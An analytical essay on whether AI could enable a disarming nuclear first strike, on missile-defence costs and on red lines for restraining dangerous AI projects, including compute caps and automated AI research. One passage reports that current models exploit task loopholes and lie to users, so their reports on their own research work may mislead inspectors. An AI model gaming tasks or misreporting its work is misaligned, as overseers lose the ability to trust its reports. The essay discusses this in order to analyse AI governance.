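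The older a sighting is, the larger the area the target could be in. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where a satellite saw it ten minutes ago, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the sighting is one minute old, the area is about 3 square kilometres, and an attacker would need far fewer nuclear warheads to blanket it. But the truck may keep moving while the warheads are in the air, so the attacker has to fire from close by, redirect them in flight or strike when the truck has stopped.

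Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear scientist, modelled the problem in detail for his doctorate at MIT. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), he found that tracking launchers from space would take at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that were cheap or already in use could defeat the system. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he adds that scholars who think launchers are becoming vulnerable implicitly assume that the crews operate them badly.

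The countermeasures include netting over roads, decoy trucks, tunnels and faster driving. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage. If AI cut costs tenfold, the radar satellites might cost tens of billions of dollars instead of hundreds, which a superpower could easily afford. That would weaken MacDonald's point about price, but the netting would still be cheap. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) likewise argue in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the technologies that might expose mobile forces could also help protect them by improving deception, communications and warning.

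Pimpale has a good reply, which is that an attacker might not need to search. In peacetime, Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons and their bombers and most of their submarines at known bases. In a surprise attack, only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. MacDonald's countermeasures would work only if the launchers were already using them. The two countries could keep more launchers on the road and more submarines on patrol all year, but this would be expensive and cause more accidents.

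### Silos and accuracy

Missile silos are at known locations, so an attacker needs accuracy and speed. Pimpale cites a 2017 finding by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that modern missiles are much more accurate than Cold War missiles. He expects future missiles to land within metres of their targets, so that very small warheads could destroy silos with little or no fallout. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier for leaders to contemplate.

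That estimate assumes the strike works. A president would also have to consider American cities, where a single surviving warhead could kill perhaps a million people. Accuracy also doesn't help against missiles that leave their silos before the warheads land. Pimpale suggests firing from submarines near the victim's coast on low, fast trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, because the victim's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and give an order. This might work against leaders who insist on careful assessment, but the threat of such a strike gives them a reason to launch before they have assessed a warning carefully.

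### Missile defence

An attacker with good enough missile defences would not have to destroy every enemy weapon in its first strike, because it could intercept the few that survived. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 per cent. If each were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24, but a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

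These interceptors try to hit warheads as they coast through space, where lightweight decoys can travel alongside them. AI might learn to tell the two apart, but the other side controls the decoys it would have to learn from. Winter-Levy notes that a rival could even rig its missile tests to mislead an AI system monitoring them.

The alternative is to hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight, before they release any warheads or decoys. Interceptors in orbit could do this over any country, but because they circle the Earth, most are out of range at any given moment. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), from a study group co-chaired by the physicist Laura Grego, estimates how many interceptors it would take to have one within reach of each missile North Korea launched at the United States.

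| North Korean attack | Interceptors in orbit if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors in orbit with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuelled missiles at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled missiles at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid-fuelled missiles are harder to stop because they burn out after about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for liquid-fuelled ones. The estimates leave out the northernmost American cities and assume that every interceptor works. Grego and her colleagues expect American defences to remain weak for 15 years even against North Korea, and they did not model an attack by Russia or China.

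The Trump administration wants to build such a system anyway. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes its Golden Dome as more or less Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan whose demands for satellites and rockets were extreme at the time. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system like the one the president ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. It would have 7,800 interceptors in orbit but could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Drag from the upper atmosphere would bring the interceptors down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit would take about 30,000 over the two decades, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7,800 Space Interceptors in $1.2 Trillion Missile*.

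General Michael Guetlein, who is in charge of Golden Dome, complains that outside estimates just multiply the cost of an older system, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Pimpale would probably agree with this criticism. But Guetlein has also told Congress that the space interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable, Defense One (2026) reported.

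Pimpale envisions about 100,000 space interceptors, which is less far-fetched than it sounds if one grants the tenfold saving. CBO's figures imply that keeping one interceptor in orbit for 20 years costs roughly $90 million. At a tenth of that price, 100,000 would cost $900 billion over those 20 years, or $45 billion a year.

They could engage about 130 missiles at once by CBO's ratio, or fewer than 30 by the American Physical Society's strictest ratio. Both figures are rough, partly because missiles launched from all over Russia would come within reach of more interceptors than missiles from one small country. A shield of this size could not stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike, which is how Pimpale would use it.

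The victim could attack the satellites before launching its surviving weapons, or use weapons that bypass the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly cross thousands of miles of ocean to reach a coast. A desperate government might also smuggle bombs into enemy territory in advance.

### Would AI make the hardware cheap?

Pimpale supports the tenfold saving with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the products. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, it would also have to cut manufacturing and launch costs by between two-thirds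 and four-fifths.

Pimpale argues that much of this cost also pays for intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, and makers spread those costs over very few units. The argument is reasonable for today's satellites, but anyone who ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread the costs over far more units with or without AI, leaving less for AI to save.

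The cost-exchange ratio is a bigger problem. Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor and a $1 million missile assumes one interceptor per missile, but CBO's figures imply that 780 interceptors must be in orbit for each missile launched at the same time. At Pimpale's prices, countering one extra missile would take $78 million worth of interceptors. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the missiles on the ground, the figure would fall to about $4 million, which still favours the side building missiles. Ground-based defences need closer to one interceptor per missile, but they have to deal with the decoys.

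The example also leaves the price of the missile unchanged, but a country only somewhat behind in AI could use it to make its own missiles, decoys and submarines more cheaply.

### Command systems and AI hacking

An attacker who could not destroy every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers, aircraft and radio links. AI could make it easier to find mobile command posts or hit satellites. It would help little against bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

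Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, and the hardest to assess. The best evidence from 2026 is Anthropic's Mythos, which finds software flaws. Pimpale thinks attackers could use such flaws to confuse or delay a victim's warning system, or to make operators distrust it, but doubts that anyone could hack one outright.

Mythos is strong evidence that AI can find weaknesses in software it can examine. To attack an isolated command system, though, someone would first have to learn what software it runs, then get code into it and keep that code hidden until the strike. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons are not on any network, and that missiles can work with technology that 1950s engineers would recognise.

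Isolation has limits, because technicians still have to install updates and spare parts, and a system for transmitting launch orders has to accept incoming messages. The 2026 advances therefore give nuclear states good reason to search their own systems for flaws, as Lalwani recommends, and the same AI can help them do it. But an attacker still would not know whether its code would work in a network it had never seen, and it could not safely test the code there because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war.

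Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership appeared to be gone. A 15-minute delay would still help an attacker whose warheads were ten minutes from the silos, so hacking is more useful as part of a larger strike than as a substitute for one.

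### Ten submarines

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and a rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, at least one submarine survives to retaliate. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each submarine.

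A missile shield would relax this requirement. If the attacker could reliably intercept everything one submarine carried, it could escape retaliation from the sea even if one submarine survived. Its chance of escaping would rise from 60 per cent to about 91 per cent, the chance that no more than one submarine survives.

The calculation assumes that each submarine's chance of survival is independent of the others', which may overstate the defender's safety. If a new sensor can find one submarine, it can probably find others of the same design. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the sensor works. If it does, the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, and if it doesn't, a 50 per cent chance. The average for each submarine is still about 95 per cent, but the chance of destroying all ten rises to 89 per cent because the submarines tend to survive or sink together.

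Because the attacker relies on the same sensor to find every submarine, a sensor failure would affect all its attacks at once. About five of the ten submarines would then survive on average, and the attacker would suffer full-scale retaliation. The attacker's overall chance of success can't be much better than its confidence in the sensor, however precise the sensor appears. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten submarines, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the breakthrough was real and that the other side had no countermeasure.

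It is hard to see how anyone could become that sure. A navy can test a sensor on its own submarines, and it can compare its tracks of foreign submarines with the dates they leave port and return. But it cannot practise destroying all of a rival's submarines within minutes, in coordination with attacks on launchers, silos and command posts. It also cannot study the decoys and tactics that the rival is saving for a war. Simulations help, but they depend on the attacker's knowledge of things the rival works hard to hide.

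Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said that an AI system knew where all of China's nuclear weapons were. He might not believe them, and even if he did, he might not risk the country on it. American leaders have passed up chances to attack before. They did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1983, Pimpale notes, a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy was also tracking most Soviet submarines at the time. But neither president thought that a rival was about to gain permanent dominance, and one who did might accept worse odds.

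Leaders might also accept destroying only part of an enemy's arsenal. Most academic theorists of deterrence hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is pointless, since the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, AI can change a crisis without defeating a second strike, by making one side think it would suffer much less than the other.

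### How large a lead, and how fast?

Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build what a disarming strike requires. If the gap stayed at seven months, then for at least the last 17 months of an American build-up, China would have AI as good as the United States had at the start. Just to cover the construction period, the lead would have to be several times as long as it is now.

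Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap will open, and argue that a country behind in AI could still harden its nuclear systems well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to widen the gap, and note that, by most projections, the recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

If a recursion sped up research tenfold, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of ordinary progress. But building a shield or a satellite network is only partly research. If a three-year programme spent half its time on design and half on testing, manufacturing and launch, designing ten times faster would shorten it to about 20 months, still far longer than the seven-month lead. Pimpale himself says that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. To win this way, the leader would need its AI to speed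 up factories and test ranges too, or to find a method that needed much less hardware.

The rival's response time matters as much as the leader's speed. Suppose the leader needs three years to build its satellites and drones. If the rival notices after one year and takes another year to dig tunnels and deploy decoys, it is ready with a year to spare. Many of these countermeasures would not need advanced AI, so the rival can stay safe without catching up, provided it notices the threat in time. But governments can be slow. Winter-Levy calls the periods in which AI outpaces a rival's ability to adapt "windows of vulnerability".

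The most worrying case may be an advance that requires no new construction. Everyone would notice a state building tens of thousands of interceptors, but its rivals might not notice if it suddenly became much better at interpreting the satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals it already collected. A fairly small lead in AI could then make a rival's second-strike forces vulnerable for a time, and the rival would not know that it had to respond. The attacker's armed forces would still need time to test the system and rewrite their war plans, and they would still have to deal with the silos and the command network. Even so, Stefanick and MacDonald are more reassuring about expensive new sensor networks than about a hidden advance in interpreting existing data.

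Pimpale's forecast would be more believable if complete satellites and interceptors became cheaper, or if a navy repeatedly tracked submarines whose crews were using decoys and trying to escape. Either would be much stronger evidence than AI systems that design parts well, though a navy that could track submarines this way would be unlikely to announce it.

### Why fear of a first strike is dangerous by itself

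A state with 100 missiles might expect a rival to destroy 80 of them in a first strike, and count on the remaining 20 to deter the attack. If it came to believe that better AI would let the rival destroy 95, it could count on only five. At that survival rate, it would need 400 missiles to keep 20.

The rival may know that its AI is no better at finding missiles than before. But it sees an arsenal that has quadrupled, would now have 80 missiles left after an attack, and is large enough to threaten the rival's own forces. This gives the rival reasons to build more missiles too.

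Launching on warning is much cheaper because it requires no new missiles. All 100 existing missiles are usable, since they leave before the enemy's warheads arrive. But leaders have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, perhaps on the advice of an AI system, and false alarms have happened several times. If leaders also suspect that someone has tampered with their sensors, they may trust neither an alarm nor the lack of one.

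Other precautions, such as driving launchers faster or letting officers in the field decide to fire, carry similar risks. Goldstein and Salib mention more extreme possibilities, such as automatic systems that fire unless someone regularly cancels the launch. Another is for a weak state to threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter everyone. Missile defences could not stop this because the weapons would not need to be launched.

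Missile defence provokes these reactions well before it offers much protection. The American Physical Society observes that a shield against nuclear missiles must be nearly perfect to protect a country decisively, but affects the arms race at once. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, which aimed to prevent such a race. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, CBO finds that the strategic effects of a system like Golden Dome are unclear because they depend on how capable a rival thinks the system is.

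A worried state could also try sabotage, but Pimpale thinks this would work only before the leading state had trained the systems that mattered. He considers a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power that armed forces use for research, but sees little reason for the leading state to sign one that mainly benefits its rival. Winter-Levy and Lalwani forecast an expensive and accident-prone arms race, which would give the leading state at least some reason to sign, because a frightened rival's mistakes would endanger the leading state's own cities.

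## Can a line be drawn between useful narrow AI and destabilising projects?

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten only destabilising AI projects and leave consumer products alone. MIRI wants to stop progress towards superintelligence while people keep using today's models. Both plans need a red line, a threshold that triggers a response when a state crosses it. A line that covers too much makes ordinary businesses targets for sabotage, while one that covers too little allows the projects that rivals fear most.

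A useful line has to separate beneficial AI from dangerous AI and be precise enough for governments to agree on whether someone has crossed it. It also has to leave enough breakout time for rivals to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that no state should be able to do what its rivals fear without crossing the line first. Several of the candidate lines fail this last requirement.

| Where the line runs | Example of crossing it | Who favours or considers something like it |
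|---|---|---|
| Generality and autonomy | Building a highly capable general system that acts on its own | Aguirre |
| Military purpose | Using AI to look for missile submarines | Pimpale, for the computing power that armed forces use in research |
| Tested capabilities | Training a model that matches expert virologists | Supporters of a moratorium that hazardous abilities would trigger |
| Training compute | Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI, and Aguirre with a higher cap |
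| Automated AI research | Setting thousands of AI systems to design their successors | Hendrycks and colleagues |

### Generality and autonomy

Aguirre's line rules out systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, which makes sense as a protection against loss of control. A program that can only predict protein shapes cannot plan an escape, and people have more chances to stop a system that acts only on request.

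The idea works much less well for nuclear stability, because a narrow system can be destabilising and a general one can do ordinary work.

| | Ordinary | Destabilising |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Predicting the shapes of proteins | Picking out missile submarines in sonar recordings |
| General AI | Drafting letters or writing a bank's software | Designing more capable AI systems |

A submarine tracker would do one job and might run on fairly modest computers. If it worked, it would threaten the forces that some countries rely on most to deter a nuclear attack, but Aguirre's three properties would not rule it out.

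Private companies already sell or advertise less alarming kinds of narrow tracking tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jing'an, a Chinese firm, boasted on social media that it had located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications, but still found their rise worrying. Surface ships are much easier to find than submarines, so this was no threat to a second strike. But it suggests that a tracking tool may have little in common with the huge projects that MAIM and the MIRI treaty are about.

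Generality and autonomy are also hard to define precisely. There is no agreed scale for generality. Autonomy depends partly on the software around a model. A system that answers questions in a chat window can work alone for hours once someone connects it to other programs and lets it act on the results. The developer can make that change quickly, so a line between passive and autonomous systems leaves almost no breakout time. Abecassis gives unsupervised software development as an example of acceptable use, but much of AI research is software development.

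### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

General AI assistants can also be dangerous when used for office work. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report made with the help of AI circulated in the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

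The claim was false. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, an analyst had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write the report. CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered where the report had come from. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the discovery to an analyst at a special operations command, while TechSpot credits officials who took a closer look. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the chatbot has not been publicly identified.

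One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, goes further and says the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have taken several more steps. The crew might have let the Americans aboard, and if there had been shooting, both governments would have had strong reasons to stop it. The evidence better supports the conclusion, still a serious one, that a chatbot's mistake almost led to an armed operation against a nuclear power's ship before anyone checked it.

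Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a security scholar, have a broader worry. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that current AI could start one by amplifying blind spots in human judgement, speeding up escalation and swamping leaders with information. The ship incident fits the first two. Analysts were reportedly under pressure to use AI to get reports out faster, and a fluent report gives readers little sign that its central claim is a guess.

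The same problem could arise in nuclear early warning, where leaders may have only minutes to decide. An AI system that summarised radar and satellite data could present a false alarm as a well-argued case for launching. It could also help leaders recognise a false alarm by flagging that the satellites had detected nothing. A complete ban on AI in warning systems would therefore give up some safety. The hard part is making sure leaders can see the evidence behind the system's advice.

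Most of the proposed lines would not have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship. The chatbot was answering a question, not acting alone, and it was not doing AI research, so limits on either would not have applied. A test for dangerous abilities would not have helped, since the trouble came from an error, and stricter limits on capability might even make such errors more common. Requiring a human to decide whether to use force would not have helped either, because humans made all the decisions, based on a false report.

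### Military purpose

A line based on military purpose would cover both the submarine tracker and the analyst's chatbot. It would also be easy to explain, since governments already distinguish civilian from military uses of many technologies.

The same AI model can often serve both useful and destabilising projects. TechSpot reports that an official told CNN a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added. Anthropic's Claude, which companies use to write software, was central to the opening American strikes on Iran. Which side of the line a model falls on therefore depends on who is using it and what for, and inspectors could not learn that by examining the model.

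A broad ban on military AI would also come too late. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy to give all three million of the department's military and civilian staff access to the best American models, according to The Jerusalem Post. American officials justify the speed by saying the United States must not fall behind China. Much of the resulting work will be budgeting and logistics, which does not threaten any country's nuclear forces.

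The line also does not cover the project that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. A company could automate its AI research to sell better products, without any military involvement, and still produce a system that makes its country dominant. Its government could then use the system for military purposes. Breakout time would depend on what else the armed forces needed. They might be able to use a model that finds software flaws within days, but a missile shield would still take years to build.

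Narrower rules on military use look more promising. Armed forces could require every intelligence report to mark the passages AI wrote, and require a person to check the original evidence before anyone acts on those passages. These rules would not limit anyone's models, and either government could adopt them alone. American officials told CNN that different parts of their government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, so the United States could improve its own practices without a treaty.

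### Tested capabilities

Another approach is to test what a model can do. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. For cyberattack, a developer might give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Such tests measure dangerous capabilities more directly than training computation does, and rules based on them would leave most harmless narrow systems unrestricted.

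A capability test score doesn't separate benefit from danger within a single skill. A model that can find flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them or a defender repair them, and its score is the same in both cases. Two tests of the same skill may also rank models differently, so a score can look more precise than it is, and governments would have to agree on which test counts.

Timing is another problem. Abecassis points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding vulnerabilities, so a company could cross the line by accident. Further training and better tools also make a model more capable after its main training, so a model that passes a safety test might fail the same test months later. If the line is the dangerous capability itself, there is no breakout time, because the developer already has the capability when the test detects it.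 Tests can give earlier warning only if they measure weaker abilities that usually come first.

If developers could remove one dangerous skill from a general model, they could keep the rest. They might try to remove hacking skills, for example, by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Suppose a company's old model scores 30 per cent on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90 per cent without this filtering and 80 per cent with it.

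Filtering would then remove only 10 of the 60 percentage points the new model would otherwise gain. This result is likely if hacking depends mostly on general skills, such as reading code and planning, which the company wants the model to have. Abecassis argues that leading models improve broadly rather than one skill at a time, which would make such a result more likely.

Filtering might work better in fields where the danger depends on specialised facts, such as how to make a particular pathogen more infectious. But if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with enough chips and expertise can try to train the missing skills back in.

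The example also shows how arbitrary a threshold can be. A limit of 75 per cent would forbid both versions of the new model. A limit of 85 per cent would allow the filtered version, although a hospital defending its network might hardly notice the difference between the two.

### Training compute

Computation is the easiest of the five to quantify. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and in principle an inspector can estimate a run's total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The limit is far below what the largest projects use, so it would also leave a lot of breakout time at first. How much is unknown, because nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty as their reason for choosing a cautious figure.

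A compute cap is a crude way to separate useful AI from dangerous AI. It would block a large model for teaching children unless officials granted an exemption, and it would probably miss a system for tracking submarines, which could be much smaller than a language model. A cap makes more sense for dangers that come mainly from large general systems.

The main problem is that a fixed compute cap gets weaker every year as training becomes more efficient. If developers make training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the cap came in.

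The real rate is also about threefold, according to the estimate behind the MIRI draft, but it is uncertain and may have risen since 2025 as AI has taken on more of the research. The table compares the threefold rate with a slower and a faster one. Its last column uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training under the cap after two years | After four years | Time until a legal run could match DeepSeek-R1 |
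|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 24 months |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 months |
| 5 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 months |

Governments could lower the cap to compensate. At the threefold rate, they would have to cut it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years and, after a little over four, to 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's treaty requires no oversight. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the treaty would leave unmonitored, can do that much computation in about a week. The lower cap would therefore be much easier to break in secret.

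The alternative is to slow the improvement in algorithms, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. If the restrictions stopped that improvement entirely, the cap would stay as strict as when it was set. If they only reduced the yearly gain from a factor of three to 1.5, the cap would permit about five times as much effective training after four years, compared with 81 times without them. But this approach depends on controlling ideas, which are harder to track than chips.

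A cap on training also does not limit how many copies of a finished model people can run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, but thousands of copies of an existing model could also be doing AI research.

### How much AI research is already automatic?

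Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from research in which AI only assists people. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing the research. The line would not affect AlphaFold, chatbots or even quite capable coding agents, but it would cover the process that both sides of the debate consider the most likely route to superintelligence.

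Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most leading developers are planning for a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, and quote Sam Altman on the prospect of doing ten years of research in one year, or in a month. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

Several large technology companies said that AI was writing a substantial part of their code, according to Scher and colleagues. But research also involves choosing experiments, interpreting the results and inventing new methods. Even if AI wrote nearly all of a company's code, that would not be a recursion if people still did the rest of the research.

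If AI became better than people at choosing experiments, compute limits would suffer too, because a developer could find new algorithms with less hardware.

An AI system's own reports may not be enough to establish how much of the research it is doing. Scher and colleagues point out that current models tend to exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users. A manager or foreign inspector who relied on such reports could badly misjudge how close a recursion was.

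In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja still described existing research as AI-assisted, so by their definition no recursion had begun. It is much less clear how far away a recursion is, because the answer could vary greatly depending on whether one looks only at who writes the code or at who chooses the experiments.

### A point or a slope?

Abecassis has three main objections to using recursion as the red line. General progress also improves AI research, so a company trying to build a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher. Automation advances in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. The line also comes too late, because fully autonomous research is about the last thing that happens before superintelligence.

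A simple calculation helps with the last two. Suppose superintelligence is ten years of research away at the human pace. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest as slowly as before, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up | Time needed for ten years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1.33 times | 7.5 years |
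| 50 per cent | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | 5 weeks |

Real projects would differ, because experiments would slow them down however fast the researchers think, and AI might find shortcuts that people would have missed. AI's share of the work would also keep rising. But the pattern would probably still hold. Raising that share from a quarter to half makes a modest difference, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the remaining time from a year to five weeks.

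So automation is a continuum, but its effects grow slowly at first and very steeply as it nears completion. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that full automation differs in an important way from today's AI-assisted research. It also supports Abecassis's complaint about lateness. In the example, a rival would have up to five years if it acted at 50 per cent, but a few weeks if it waited until it was certain.

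A line drawn at fully autonomous AI research would also be easy to evade. A company could keep a handful of people to approve the AI systems' plans and truthfully deny having crossed the line. If those people did 1 per cent of the work, the project would still go 100 times as fast. A lower threshold, such as AI doing half the research, would be harder to evade in this way, but governments would have to agree on how to measure AI's share. A developer could estimate that share from its own records, but a rival government would not want to rely on the developer's figures when deciding whether to sabotage the project.

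Hendrycks and Khoja have a fairly good answer to the spillover objection, although they don't present it as one. They draw the line at an activity, and a company may own a model that could do AI research without setting thousands of copies to work on it, just as a state can own missiles without launching them. Progress in general programming would therefore not trigger a response by itself. The weakness is again breakout time, because a company that already has the model and the chips could switch them very quickly from serving customers to doing research.

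To the objection that a rival would act too late, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that Abecassis considers possible. A rival that needed three months to become sure and one more to act would have eight months to spare if the recursion took a year, but would be too late if it took ten weeks. Both sides are relying on forecasts, because nobody has observed a recursion. A cautious government would have to plan for the shorter times, since it can recover from acting early more easily than from acting late, unless acting early starts a war.

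Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also influence how people behave despite relying on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give a bare threshold of "AGI" as an example. Between a precise line and one that vague, they expect governments to clarify their positions through continuing talks and, as a last resort, early acts of sabotage.

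Ambiguity can help with the problem of small steps. A developer can go right up to a precise line and stop, but if the line is vague, every further step carries some risk, and a cautious developer will stop sooner. Tax law, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as an unusually exact and fragile part of the law, shows the weakness of precise rules, because people with skilled accountants can do whatever the rules fail to forbid.

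The comparison with the power grid is weaker. A blackout is a single event that everyone notices, and the only uncertainty is how large it must be to cross the line. AI research may involve no such event, and the two governments may disagree about whether anything has happened. Hardly anyone profits from coming close to blacking out a foreign country, but an AI company profits from almost every increase in automation, so it will keep moving towards the line unless someone stops it.

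The comparison with legal terms such as "reasonable" has a similar problem. Those terms work because a court can decide afterwards what they meant, and both parties have to accept the ruling. Washington and Beijing have no such court for AI. If American leaders put the line at 90 per cent automation and Chinese leaders put it at 50 per cent, each side could believe that it was keeping to the rules while the other was preparing an unprovoked attack.

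### Matching the line to the response

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that a single line must determine every response. If states attached different responses to different lines, they could avoid some of the trade-off between leaving enough time to act and having a good enough reason to use force.

Crossing a compute threshold could oblige a developer to declare its project and answer questions. A moderate level of automation or a worrying test result could trigger an on-site inspection. States could then reserve the threat of sabotage for projects that refused inspection or began large-scale recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for something similar, arguing that even if recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line, inspections would help states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins.

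Using the line to trigger inspections would suit a compute cap quite well, because an outdated cap does less damage if crossing it only leads to an inspection. Officials could revise the cap every year without deciding whether to go to war over it. A vague line would also be safer, since a developer that misjudged it would first face an inspection instead of a cyberattack. Abecassis would still object that states have to agree on inspections before they can rely on them, and at present neither the United States nor China has accepted any.

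Graduated lines would help with large general projects, which Hendrycks and colleagues and MIRI consider the most dangerous. They would not help much with the submarine tracker. A state worried about that would do better to seek limits on the underwater drones, satellites and interceptors that an attacker would also need, most of which take years to build. A navy that only got better at interpreting its existing sonar recordings might not cross any of these lines.

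## Could a rival see the line being crossed?

A state can't respond to a violation it doesn't know about, so both MAIM and a ban depend on detection. Some of the evidence is public. Anyone who buys satellite photographs can watch a data centre being built and estimate how much electricity it will use, and trade records give some idea of how many chips a country imports. But a photograph can't show which algorithms the chips are running, whether they are training a new model or serving customers, or what a company does with its best models before release.

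Most of the candidate red lines, including generality, hacking ability and the share of research that AI does, concern software and how people use it inside an AI lab. Training compute is a partial exception because it takes chips and power, but even these show an outsider only that a large training run is possible, not that one is under way.

### Two data centres from above

In November 2026 two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published a detailed attempt to measure a Chinese data centre from outside. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compare Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They estimate that Horinger, though probably one of the largest in China, has only about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power.

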